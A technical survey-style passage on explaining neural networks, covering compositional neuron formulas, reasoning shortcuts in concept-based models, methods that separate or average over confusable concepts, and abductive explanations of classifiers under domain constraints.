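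Comparing the labels with each other exposes the redundancy, and doesn't require running the network. "Gray" and its synonym share 78 of their 86 combined pixels, an IoU of 0.91. "Red" and "gray" share no pixels, so the term "red" describes behavior that "gray" can't account for. But if most of the red and gray objects are matte and the others are shiny, the neuron may be responding to matte surfaces rather than to color.

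### Neurons that fire for unrelated things

To find out what the "or"s meant, Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons by hand, together with their ten-label formulas. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% fired for at least some unrelated ones. They divided the 88 meaningful neurons into three groups:

- 50 had formulas made of related words, for example words to do with towers or bathrooms.
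- 28 responded to something coherent although the words were not obviously related. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images showed that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the concept set has no label.
- 10 responded to a special case of a label, such as water that isn't blue.

The wording of an explanation doesn't show whether a neuron detects one shared feature or several unrelated things. Someone who read only "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" would probably count the vertical-rails neuron among those that fire for unrelated things. Other images can help distinguish the two interpretations, because a detector of vertical rails should also fire on a fence with vertical bars but not on a cradle with solid sides.

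These figures describe one layer of one network in 2020, and they depend on which activations one considers. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula for each range. They also inspected 128 neurons and found that about 85% fired for unrelated concepts. Part of the increase comes from their stricter criterion, which counted a neuron's concepts as related only if the labels from all five ranges were related. They add that this judgment is subjective and the numbers are only indicative.

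For the weakest activations, La Rosa and colleagues found that many neurons had nearly the same formula, often a list of colors such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". As a control, they applied the method to untrained networks and found formulas of this kind in every activation range. So the search returns a list of common colors when the activations are effectively random. If a trained neuron gets a formula like "red or gray", it is worth checking whether an untrained one would get it too.

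Sometimes there is good evidence that the network itself joins two unrelated things. Mu and Andreas found a neuron that contributes to the label "clean room" and also fires for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit didn't work across the other networks they tried, so this "or" belongs to that one network and is hard to attribute to the concept set.

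Longer formulas also make neurons look more different from each other. With single labels, 15 of the 512 neurons had the label "pool table", and only 42% of the labels used were assigned to just one neuron. With formulas of up to three labels, 97% of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that neurons are highly specialized. They may be right, but there are billions of possible three-label formulas, so two neurons that do almost the same thing could easily get different ones.

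### Beam search and optimal search

Beam search might cause some of the odd terms, since it discards most formulas early. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, measured how often it misses the best formula. Their algorithm always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those that are within a maximum length, are built by adding one label at a time, and use no label twice.

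Trying every formula would take far too long, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without computing their scores. To do this, it divides the labeled pixels into "unique elements", which have exactly one label, and "common elements", which have several. For unique elements, the effect of each operator is easy to calculate:

- OR keeps the unique elements of both sides, so one can simply add up the counts.
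- AND removes all unique elements, because a pixel with only one label can't satisfy two.
- AND NOT keeps all the unique elements of the left side.

In the example above, if the red and gray pixels have no other labels, the counts for "gray" and "red" are enough to give the exact score of 0.64. With the synonym they aren't enough, because 78 pixels have both labels and the score depends on which of those the neuron fires on. The counts still give an upper and a lower limit. The algorithm uses such limits to compute the highest and lowest IoU that each unfinished formula could reach, and it drops any formula whose highest possible IoU is below another formula's lowest.

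La Rosa and Gilpin compared beam search with an optimal search on 1,198 labels that often overlap. Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet (three image-recognition networks of different designs). In most of these cases, the optimal formula contained different labels. Where the two searches disagreed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 for the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 for the DenseNet. La Rosa and Gilpin regard neurons with an IoU below 0.04 as not interpretable, so many of the DenseNet cases probably concern neurons that no formula describes well. The optimal search took about 96 minutes per neuron, compared with about two minutes for the fastest beam searches.

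Formulas with similar scores can still differ in meaning. For one neuron, beam search found (table OR sink) AND white, with an IoU of 0.036. The optimal formula was (white AND table) OR sink, with an IoU of 0.040. Only the first formula requires a sink to be white.

In another case the two searches found formulas with the same score:

- Beam search: (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- Optimal search: (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

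The first formula suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so La Rosa and Gilpin call that part of the formula "unverified" and prefer the second version, which leaves it out. Their preference is reasonable, but testing it would require a picture of a ball pit in a dining room. The two formulas pick out exactly the same pixels in this dataset, so no score computed on it can decide between them.

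Better search also can't remove terms that raise the score. "Gray OR synonym" has a higher IoU than "gray", so even a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula will rank it higher.

### When the right concept is missing

If the concept set has no label for what a neuron detects, the search can only return related labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user name any concepts and use an image-segmentation model to mark the pixels where they occur. One of their neurons appeared to detect shops or shop windows, but their dataset had no label for either. The search returned related concepts such as "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. When La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts and reran the search, the new concepts appeared in the explanation and the IoU rose.

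According to La Rosa and Gilpin, users can't damage an explanation by suggesting a wrong concept, because the search discards concepts that fit the neuron worse than the existing ones. This seems right for concepts unrelated to the neuron, but the search offers less protection against near-synonyms, which can fit well and raise the score.

They also compared explanations based on human labels with explanations based on the segmentation model's labels, for the same neurons and images. In the range of strongest activations, the two versions shared only 56% of their labels. One neuron got "CD player" from the human labels and "video player" from the model's, probably for the same kind of object. Since the network was the same, differences like this come from the labels. An "or" can therefore be checked by explaining the network with two different concept sets. If it appears with only one of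 them, it may come from the concept set rather than the network.

### Testing each side of the "or"

Another way to check an "or" is to show the neuron new images. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a neuron's description, then compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on ordinary photographs. One of their scores, the AUC, is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more strongly than a random photograph, so a description no better than chance scores 0.5. They first tested this on output neurons, whose correct descriptions they knew. For a ResNet-18, correct descriptions scored 0.98 on average and random ones 0.47.

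Testing red and gray separately can show whether both belong in "red or gray". Suppose a neuron always responds more strongly to gray pictures than to the photographs, but no more strongly to red pictures than to the photographs. A batch with equal numbers of red and gray pictures would score about 0.75, which looks like reasonable support for "red or gray". Separate batches would score 1 for gray and 0.5 for red, showing that "red" doesn't belong. The test would not catch a near-synonym such as "silver-gray", because pictures of silver-gray objects are also pictures of gray objects.

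All of this evidence is about what makes a neuron fire. Mu and Andreas caution against treating their formulas as causal proof. Finding out whether the classifier's output depends on the neuron's response to red requires an intervention.

### When "red or gray" is a single literal

For a whole classifier, research on features with more than two values, such as color, gives an exact standard for when "red or gray" is the right explanation. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) defines a literal as a set of values of one feature, so "the color is red or gray" is one literal, color ∈ {red, gray}. The set must leave out at least one value, because a literal that allowed all eight CLEVR colors would exclude nothing.

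Ji and Darwiche use the example of a classifier that predicts whether patients are susceptible to a disease. It classifies Susan, who is over 55, has blood type A and is overweight, as susceptible. An ordinary explanation uses only Susan's own values, such as age ≥ 55 and blood type A, which are enough for this result whatever her weight. But blood type B would have led to the same result, so Ji and Darwiche give the more general explanation age ≥ 55 and blood type ∈ {A, B}. They then describe a second classifier that gives the same result for Susan and has the same ordinary explanations, but whose general explanation contains blood type ∈ {A, O}. Leaving out the "or" would therefore hide a real difference between the two classifiers.

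Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, give a procedure for finding such sets. An inflated explanation assigns each feature j in the rule a set of values Eⱼ, which includes the value of the example being explained. It has to satisfy

for every possible input x: if xⱼ ∈ Eⱼ for every feature j in the rule, then κ(x) = c,

where κ is the classifier and c is the class of the example. The procedure starts with the example's own values and tries to add the others one at a time. After each addition it checks whether the guarantee still holds for all inputs, and if not, it takes the value out again.

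In one of their examples, a classifier predicts accident risk from a driver's age group and car color. It predicts no risk for any adult (a group that excludes young adults and seniors). For everyone else it predicts a risk if the car is red, blue, green or black. Starting from a young adult with a red car, the procedure rejects "adult" and accepts "senior". It then accepts blue, green and black and rejects silver and white. The result is

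age ∈ {young adult, senior} ∧ color ∈ {red, blue, green, black} → risk.

The values missing from this rule are informative too. Silver and white are missing because adding either would make the rule false, whereas a label may be missing from a neuron's formula only because the formula had reached its maximum length.

For the CLEVR rule at the start of this section, the standard requires every large red object and every large gray object to go to class 1, whatever its shape and material. A single large red sphere in another class would remove "red". This is much stricter than the IoU test, which accepted "red" for a neuron that fired on only 30 of 50 red pixels.

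Whether an "or" is true of the network may also depend on the rest of the rule. Suppose a class contains red cubes, red cylinders and gray cubes, but no gray cylinders. For a red cube, both "cube ∧ color ∈ {red, gray}" and "red ∧ shape ∈ {cube, cylinder}" are correct. Combining the two sets into "color ∈ {red, gray} ∧ shape ∈ {cube, cylinder}" would wrongly include gray cylinders.

Ji and Darwiche apply the same idea to explanations of what would have changed the decision. For Susan, an ordinary explanation is "overweight or blood type A". She can violate it in six ways, by combining one of the other two weight categories with one of the other three blood types, but only some of these change the answer to no. The general version is "overweight or blood type ∈ {A, B, AB}". Only two combinations violate it, and both change the answer.

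Checking every possible input is demanding but feasible for some classifiers. Izza and colleagues tested their procedure on 38 datasets, using random forests that combine the votes of 100 decision trees. Computing an explanation took 7 seconds on average. They acknowledge that formal methods like theirs don't scale to every kind of model. For a network that takes images as input, "every large red object" covers an enormous number of pictures, so in practice one can only test a sample.

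A classifier that takes concept symbols as input is a more promising case, but it needs a suitable concept set. If the only available symbol covers both red and gray, the procedure has no separate value "red" to add or reject. If each color has its own yes/no symbol, an impossible object that is both red and gray can make the guarantee fail. Izza and colleagues' forests also used one yes/no input per value, but their program handled each feature's inputs as a group. One could do the same for CLEVR's eight human color labels, but learned symbols aren't already grouped by property.

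## Why does training split some concepts and mix others, and can it be made not to?

Training adjusts a network to improve a score, usually its accuracy on the labels or how well a decoder can rebuild the input. Neither score measures whether each concept symbol stands for exactly one property, so duplicate, split and mixed concepts can all remain after training.

Splitting a concept into copies can lower the training penalty without changing the predictions. Suppose a classifier adds up weighted concept symbols, and "gray" should add 2 to the score for class 1. One gray symbol with weight 2 does this, and so do two copies with weight 1 each. Both options give the same predictions, so their accuracy is the same. But many training procedures also penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for the single symbol and only 1 + 1 = 2 for the two copies.

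Reconstruction doesn't discourage copies either. A decoder that receives "gray" from four blocks can rebuild a gray object at least as well as one that receives it from only one. Splitting purple into two clusters is equally harmless, as long as whatever uses the clusters treats both as purple.

Mixed concepts survive when no label depends on the difference. If all red and gray objects belong to class 1 and no others do, then

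p(class 1) = p(red) + p(gray).

A network gets the same score whether it is certain an object is red, is certain it is gray, or gives each color 0.5. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum to illustrate the general problem. Nine pairs of digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10. A network could report 8 and 2 for every such pair, and the mistake could not be detected from the label.

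### Reasoning shortcuts

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a model predicts the labels correctly from concepts that have the wrong meaning. The term comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines networks that recognize concepts with logical rules that derive a label from them. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a self-driving car with the rule

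pedestrian ∨ red light → stop.

The training images are labeled with the correct action, but not with whether there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can then learn a mixed concept, such as a symbol named "red light" that is active for both pedestrians and red lights, and the car still stops whenever it should. Suppose someone then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If a pedestrian activates only the "red light" symbol, the exception applies in an emergency and the car doesn't stop for the pedestrian.

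Here the rule is fixed in advance. A concept bottleneck model usually learns the rule as well, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, describe such a model by two functions. The function α turns the true concepts g of an input into learned concepts c, and β turns the learned concepts into a label. The correct rule, which works on the true concepts, is β\*. A concept may have many values, so color counts as one concept with eight values. The model has the intended semantics if

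α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))),

where P reorders the concepts and ψ renames the values of each concept separately, in a way that can be undone. According to the first equation, each learned concept matches one true concept except for its name. According to the second, the learned rule undoes the renaming and then applies the correct rule. Such a model may call gray "7", but it may not give red and gray the same value, because no function could then recover which was which.

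A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that fits the training labels as well as possible but lacks the intended semantics. A model that mixes red and gray is such a shortcut whenever no training label depends on the difference between them.

A small example shows how common such models can be. Suppose every object is red, gray or blue, and the red and gray ones belong to class 1. If the rule is fixed as red ∨ gray → class 1, four ways of naming the colors give correct labels, because red and gray objects can each be called either "red" or "gray", while blue objects must be called "blue". One of the four names the colors correctly. The other three are shortcuts, of which one swaps red and gray and two give both colors the same name.

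If the model has three symbols of its own and also learns the rule, 18 combinations of α and β give correct labels. Six have the intended semantics, one for each way of assigning the three symbols to the three colors. In the other 12, red and gray share a symbol. Because the learned symbols have no names, swapping red and gray is no longer a mistake, so every remaining shortcut mixes the two colors.

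A second task that puts red in one class and both gray and blue in another would eliminate all 12. Each color would then have its own pair of labels, so no two could share a symbol. Bortolotti and colleagues recommend training on several tasks for this reason, but concede that collecting enough of them can be hard. They also prove that a task with no shortcuts of the kind counted here, in which α and β assign definite values, has none that spread probability over several values either. In the proof, they assume that the input determines the true concepts, that these determine the label, and that the model can't raise its confidence in a label by being unsure about the concepts.

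The main example is predicting whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. A model can answer correctly while reducing each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, which mixes the ten digits into two concepts. Even with only the digits 0 to 4, the task has 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model learns the rule.

The learned rule can also be wrong. If the training data never contain an even digit followed by an odd one, the model can learn to subtract the second parity from the first. This gives the right answer for even-even (0), odd-odd (0) and odd-even (1), but −1 instead of 1 for even-odd.

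The theory doesn't directly cover the symbol H5, "red or gray", because NCB learned its concepts by reconstruction and not from labels. But the cause may be similar. If block H had been the only source of color, mixing red and gray would have caused visible errors in the rebuilt images. Since blocks C, O and P also carried color, block H could mix the two with little added error. The theory also doesn't cover copies, because it assumes that there are as many learned concepts as true ones.

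### Do trained models take these shortcuts?

A model may not learn a shortcut even when many are possible, so Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models to check. They scored labels and concepts with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Before scoring the concepts, they matched the learned ones to the true ones as well as possible.

A concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels scored 0.99 for concepts when predicting the sum of two digits, a task with no shortcuts. When it only had to predict whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for labels but 0.09 for concepts. On a version of CLEVR with three classes and two to four objects per image, it scored 0.99 for labels and 0.19 for concepts. Another model that was given the correct rules in advance did little better on CLEVR, scoring 0.25 for concepts.

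Bortolotti and colleagues suspect a simplicity bias, where training tends to find concepts and rules simpler than the correct ones. They also measured how far each model had collapsed different concepts into one. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.01 on sums, 0.66 on the odd-or-even task, and 0.35 on CLEVR. Training may therefore favor mixed concepts whenever the labels allow them.

They then tried three additions to the loss that need no concept labels:

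- Reconstruction requires the model to rebuild the image from its concepts.
- Entropy maximization spreads activity evenly over the available concept values.
- Contrastive learning gives altered versions of the same image similar concepts.

None of the three methods improved the concepts or the rules on the odd-or-even task, even in combination. Reconstruction should make the parity shortcut impossible, since a model can't redraw a 4 if it knows only that the digit is even. Contrastive learning reduced the collapse, so the models kept more digits apart, but the resulting symbols still didn't match the digits.

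Concept labels helped more. The next table shows label scores for the training data described above, in which an even digit never comes before an odd one. "Rule examples" pair true concepts with the correct label and train the rule directly.

| Extra supervision | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit, then odd |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rule examples | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
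| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Concept labels lowered performance on familiar pairs by about two points. On their own, they didn't make the model reliable on new pairs, because they correct α but don't constrain β. Bortolotti and colleagues note that when two concepts are strongly correlated, the learned rule can use either. So in CLEVR-Hans3, even perfect labels for "gray" and "cube" would not stop a network from relying on gray.

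### Checking the constraints before training

One can sometimes find shortcuts without training anything. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider the possible ways to assign a concept name to each output of the network. An assignment is valid if it satisfies every constraint of the task. The correct assignment is always valid, and any other valid assignment is a shortcut.

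In their simplest example, four outputs should get the names 0, 1, 2 and 3. The names of the first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the names of the middle two. Eight assignments that use each name once satisfy both constraints. One of them is the intended assignment, and the other seven are shortcuts.

Swapping two names at a time and checking whether the constraints still hold can reveal a shortcut, but it doesn't find every shortcut. For example, suppose three outputs must follow each other in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two names breaks the cycle, so the check finds nothing, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 2 with 0 preserves the cycle and is therefore a shortcut.

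Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program took at most about half a second on each of eight benchmark tasks, although it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts. With each name used exactly once, two tasks had no shortcuts, while CLE4EVR, a task based on CLEVR-style scenes, had 5,759. That number is an upper limit because the constraints came from only a few artificial examples, and a full training set could rule out more assignments.

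Requiring each name to be used exactly once excludes mixed concepts, so Takemura and colleagues also counted assignments that repeat names. MNIST-Half, a task about sums of the digits 0 to 4, has no shortcuts if each name appears once but two if names can repeat. In one of these, the digits 2 and 4 both get the name 3. A task that has no shortcuts when each name is used once can therefore still produce a symbol for "red or gray", unless training forces the network to use every name.

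A few labels may be enough to remove any shortcuts. With k shortcuts and r names, this takes at least log_r(k + 1) labels, rounded up, and never more than the number of outputs whose name is in doubt. In the example with seven shortcuts, the minimum is log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to two, and two labels are enough. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two valid assignments, and learning that the second means 1 leaves only the correct one.

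These figures assume that each output already responds to exactly one digit and we just don't know which one. A real network may not have separated the digits yet, in which case labeling one image doesn't establish what an output means for other images.

### One labeled example per concept

Galván-López and colleagues tested how much one labeled image per concept helps when the network still has to learn to recognize the concepts. Their method, Soft-PNet, makes altered versions of each labeled image and averages their encodings to get a prototype z_c for concept c. The probability that a new image x shows concept c depends on its distance from each prototype:

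p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²) / Σ_c′ exp(−‖f(x) − z_c′‖²),

where f(x) is the network's encoding of the image. The training loss has two parts:

L = L_proto + λ L_KL.

L_proto keeps encodings of the labeled images close to the right prototype. For L_KL, the program takes several combinations of concepts that are consistent with the label, weights them by how well they match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the weighted average. If two images are labeled with the sum 10 and look most like the prototypes for 3 and 7, the pair 3 and 7 gets the most weight. λ sets the importance of this term.

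The table compares Soft-PNet with a method that uses no labeled examples and with a 2025 prototype method that needs a separate hand-written loss for each task.

| Task | Accuracy on | No labeled examples | 2025 prototype method | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits | digits | 27% | 85% | 96% |
| | sums | 5% | 74% | 93% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | digits | 32% | 99% | 99% |
| | valid or invalid board | 76% | 91% | 90% |
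| Patterns of colored shapes | shapes and colors | not tested | 91% | 90% |
| | patterns | not tested | 84% | 82% |

The Sudoku results clearly show a reasoning shortcut. Without labeled examples, the network judged 76% of the boards correctly while recognizing only 32% of the digits. Labeled examples improved both figures, so better concepts did not reduce label accuracy here. Soft-PNet was one or two points less accurate than the older prototype method on boards and patterns, but each method's results varied by more than that between runs.

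Galván-López and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the prototypes, which are labeled images, accuracy on Sudoku boards fell from 90% to 60%. They call this the most damaging change, but in their results board accuracy fell further, to 51%, when the program considered only one combination of concepts at a time. Digit accuracy was also lower in that case, at 73% compared with 90% without the prototypes.

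One red object and one gray object would give each color its own prototype. Each color would have only one symbol, so gray couldn't have duplicates. But if the gray example were a large cube, similarity to its prototype might partly reflect size or shape. The method also needs a list of concepts and the rule that connects them to the labels, and NCB requires neither.

### Staying uncertain between red and gray

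If neither the labels nor any examples separate red from gray, the model could at least report that it can't tell them apart. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, propose a simple way to do this. They take the set G of all ways to rename the concept values that leave every label unchanged, and average the network's predictions over them:

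p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) Σ_{g∈G} p(g⁻¹(c) | x).

If red and gray always have the same label and blue has a different one, G contains two renamings, one that changes nothing and one that swaps red and gray. Suppose the network gives an object a probability of 0.90 for red, 0.04 for gray and 0.06 for blue. Averaging over the two renamings gives red and gray 0.47 each and leaves blue at 0.06. The probability of "red or gray" stays 0.94, so the predicted label can't change.

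Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on handwritten digits from 0 to 5. The labels put 1 and 2 in one group and 3, 4 and 5 in another, with 0 on its own. A network trained on these labels usually identified digits with high confidence but was often wrong. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.588 on the grouped digits. Averaging reduced this to 0.013, and label accuracy stayed at 99.6%.

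An alternative called BEARS trains several networks to disagree about the concepts and combines their predictions. With five networks, its calibration error was 0.102. Pushing the networks harder to disagree lowered label accuracy to 68% without reliably improving calibration.

The comparison favors averaging because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf gave it the correct groups. They acknowledge that the experiment shows the benefit of using the groups, not whether a program could discover them from data. Averaging also doesn't help the network recognize digits. The network now gives every digit in a group the same probability, so choosing one would be a guess. But in an explanation, "red or gray" would then clearly mean that the color is one of the two and that the training labels don't determine which.

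### Penalizing overlap between concepts

Prototypes and averaging both start from a known list of concepts. When a model discovers its own concepts, one can instead add a loss that penalizes them for being too similar. An early example is *EDUCE* (Bouchacourt and Denoyer, 2019), a text classifier that predicts a text's category from a few yes/no concept symbols.

For each symbol c, EDUCE selects an excerpt s_c of about three to ten words and decides from it whether the symbol is active (z_c = 1) or inactive (z_c = 0). A linear classifier then predicts the category from the zeros and ones alone. During training, an additional concept classifier sees each excerpt that activated a symbol and has to guess which symbol it was. The loss is

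L = L_output + λ L_concept, with L_concept = −Σ_c z_c log p(c | s_c),

where L_output measures errors in the predicted category and p(c | s_c) is the probability that the concept classifier gives to the right symbol. If two symbols select the same excerpts, the concept classifier can do no better than 50:50, and each excerpt costs log 2, or about 0.69. If every symbol has its own kind of excerpt, the cost can approach zero.

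Bouchacourt and Denoyer compared EDUCE with two variants, one without L_concept and one that replaces it with a penalty on the number of active symbols. After training, they measured how well a new classifier could match excerpts to symbols, which the table lists as concept accuracy. All models except the ordinary network had ten symbols.

| Model | DBPedia: labels | DBPedia: concepts | AGNews: labels | AGNews: concepts |
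|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDUCE | 97.0% | 82.4% | 87.5% | 78% |
| Without L_concept | 97.4% | 25.9% | 88.2% | 31.0% |
| Penalty on active symbols | 96.5% | 44% | 86.3% | 56% |
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | – | 92.1% | – |

L_concept made the symbols much easier to tell apart and lowered label accuracy by only 0.4 points on DBPedia and 0.7 on AGNews. Most of the accuracy gap to the ordinary network came from reducing each text to ten yes/no symbols, which had already lowered accuracy by 1.4 and 3.9 points, respectively. Penalizing active symbols was worse on both measures.

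However, the loss compares excerpts, not the texts in which a symbol is active. Two symbols could be copies, active on the same news stories, yet the concept classifier could easily distinguish them if one responded to "prime minister" and the other to "parliament". Something similar may have happened when Bouchacourt and Denoyer applied EDUCE to beer reviews. Concept accuracy was 92.8%, yet two of the ten symbols mostly selected passages about how the beer feels in the mouth. One favored words such as "creamy" and "smooth", and the other general praise such as "mouthfeel is wonderful".

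The loss also does little to prevent mixed concepts. Bouchacourt and Denoyer interpret one of the AGNews symbols as covering both corporations and petrol. The concept classifier can learn to assign both kinds of excerpt to that symbol, as long as no other symbol selects them. In an image model, a similar loss could also fail to penalize a symbol for red and gray if no other symbol responded to either color.

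## Why can several different rules explain the same network equally well?

Suppose a concept set contains a symbol L for "large" and four symbols for gray, G1 to G4, and a network outputs yes when L and at least three of the gray symbols are active. For a large gray object that activates all five, L ∧ G1 ∧ G2 ∧ G3 explains the output, because these four symbols are enough for a yes whether or not G4 is active. L ∧ G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4 explains it just as well, and so do two other combinations. If the four gray symbols always have the same value, L and any one of them are enough.

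Which of these rules count as explanations depends on what we require of an explanation and on which inputs we consider possible.

### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of an input's own feature values that guarantees the prediction and contains no value it could do without. For a classifier κ and an input x, a set E of values from x guarantees the prediction if

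for every input y: if y agrees with x on E, then κ(y) = κ(x).

A set E of feature values is an abductive explanation if it guarantees the classifier's prediction and no smaller set within E does. When the classifier works on concept symbols, the values are "active" and "inactive".

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such an explanation a "sufficient reason"; another common name is "prime implicant". In the paper's example, a classifier admits an applicant because she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. Other reasons may also be sufficient for the same decision. Ji and Darwiche generalized ordinary explanations of this kind to sets of values.

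An abductive explanation isn't necessarily the shortest one. *ExplAIner* (2026) gives an example with four features in which one explanation fixes features 1 and 2, and another fixes features 1, 3 and 4. The second is longer, but no value can be removed from either.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes the usual way to find an abductive explanation. A program starts with all the values of the input and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it checks whether any input that matches the remaining values gets a different prediction. If so, it puts the value back. For the large gray object, the program can remove G1 because the other three gray symbols are enough. It must then keep the rest, which gives L ∧ G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4. If it tries G4 first, it ends with L ∧ G1 ∧ G2 ∧ G3, so the order of removal alone determines which of the four explanations the user sees.

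*Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction* (2025) has useful terms for this situation, although it deals with logical theories, not classifiers. A literal is necessary if it occurs in every minimal explanation, and relevant if it occurs in at least one. Here L is necessary, and each gray symbol is relevant but not necessary. A user who sees only one explanation can't tell which of its literals are necessary.

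*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) points out that one explanation may not be enough, while the full list may be incomprehensible. It proposes combining all the explanations into a score for each feature. Even a simple count shows that L appears in all four explanations and each gray symbol in three.

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) says that the requirement that nothing be superfluous identifies "the inputs the model actually relies on". If every combination of values is possible, every symbol in an abductive explanation does affect the classifier. If we leave one out, some input y that matches the remaining symbols gets a different prediction, and changing only that symbol in y back to its original value restores the original prediction. But the explanation can omit other symbols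 that also matter. In the example, each of the four explanations omits a gray symbol that the network uses.

### Explanations when some inputs are impossible

Five yes/no symbols have 32 patterns. If the four gray symbols always agree, only four of these patterns can occur, since an object is either large or not, and either gray or not. We can then relax the definition and require only that

for every possible input y: if y agrees with x on E, then κ(y) = κ(x).

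Under the domain constraint, L ∧ G1 guarantees a yes, because whenever G1 is active the other gray symbols are too. The same is true of L ∧ G2, L ∧ G3 and L ∧ G4. There are still four explanations, but each has two literals instead of four.

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) proves that every explanation that ignores constraints contains one that uses them, so taking constraints into account never makes explanations longer. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, "the patient got A and did not get B" can be shortened to "the patient got A".

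A program can use existing software by treating every impossible input as if it had the same prediction as the input being explained, so that impossible inputs can't serve as counterexamples. Gorji and Rubin show that giving them the opposite prediction produces the longest explanations.

They tested their approach on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The tree has a separate yes/no feature for each of seven age groups. For one patient, the explanation without constraints was

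not in age group 6 ∧ not in age group 7 ∧ motor score 5 ∧ pupil score 1.

Once the program knew that each patient belongs to exactly one age group, it also found

age group 1 ∧ motor score 5 ∧ pupil score 1.

The new explanation is shorter but applies to fewer patients. Gorji and Rubin return both explanations because choosing one requires a preference for brevity or generality. The same choice arises in CLEVR between "gray" and "not red and not blue".

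Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. Another of their trees predicts whether player X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. For one board, the prediction had 8 explanations without constraints and 11 with the constraint that a square can't contain both an X and an O. Adding the rules that X moves first and the players take turns raised the number to 46. One of these explanations doesn't include any X's, only the conditions that three particular squares are empty and a fourth contains an O. In a valid game, these conditions guarantee that X has won.

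### Superfluous, redundant and too many

In *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, Cooper and Amgoud (2024) identify three problems that remain even when a program checks only the possible inputs.

Some explanations are superfluous. In one example, a classifier answers yes exactly when feature f₁ is 0, and the constraint is that f₂ can be 0 only if f₁ is also 0. For an input where both are 0, "f₂ = 0" guarantees the answer and is therefore an abductive explanation, even though the classifier ignores f₂. Similarly, if a network answers yes to everything that isn't blue, then "gray" is a valid explanation of its answer for a gray object, whether or not the network uses the symbol for gray. So under constraints, an explanation can include symbols that don't affect the classifier.

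Some explanations are redundant. Cooper and Amgoud consider a classifier that outputs "yes" for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant, with the constraint that only women can be pregnant. For a pregnant woman, "she is a woman" and "she is pregnant" are both abductive explanations. The second adds nothing because the first already covers everyone who is pregnant.

Finally, there can be far too many explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only the last of n features, and that feature is 1 exactly when at least k of the others are 1, where k is n/2 rounded down. If all features are 1, any k of the other n − 1 features guarantee the prediction, so there are

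C(n − 1, k) + 1

explanations, where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n − 1. (Cooper and Amgoud print C(n, k), but the last feature can't be among the k.) With 21 features, this gives 184,757 explanations, and only one of them names the feature that the classifier uses.

Copies in a concept set cause a similar increase. If a rule needs five properties and the concept set has four identical copies of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to write the rule with one symbol per property, all true of the same objects.

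### Choosing by coverage

Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing explanations by their coverage, the set of possible inputs that an explanation applies to. "Woman" covers all women and "pregnant" covers only some of them, so they keep "woman". Likewise, "not blue" covers more objects than "gray". In the example with 21 features, only the explanation that names the last feature remains.

They define three new types of explanation, each stricter than the one before. The table shows how many explanations of each type the large gray object has, assuming its four gray symbols always agree.

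| Type | Requirement | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive, ignoring constraints | Guarantees the prediction for all inputs, with no value to spare | 4, with four literals each |
| Abductive, with constraints | Guarantees it for all possible inputs, with no value to spare | 4, with two literals each |
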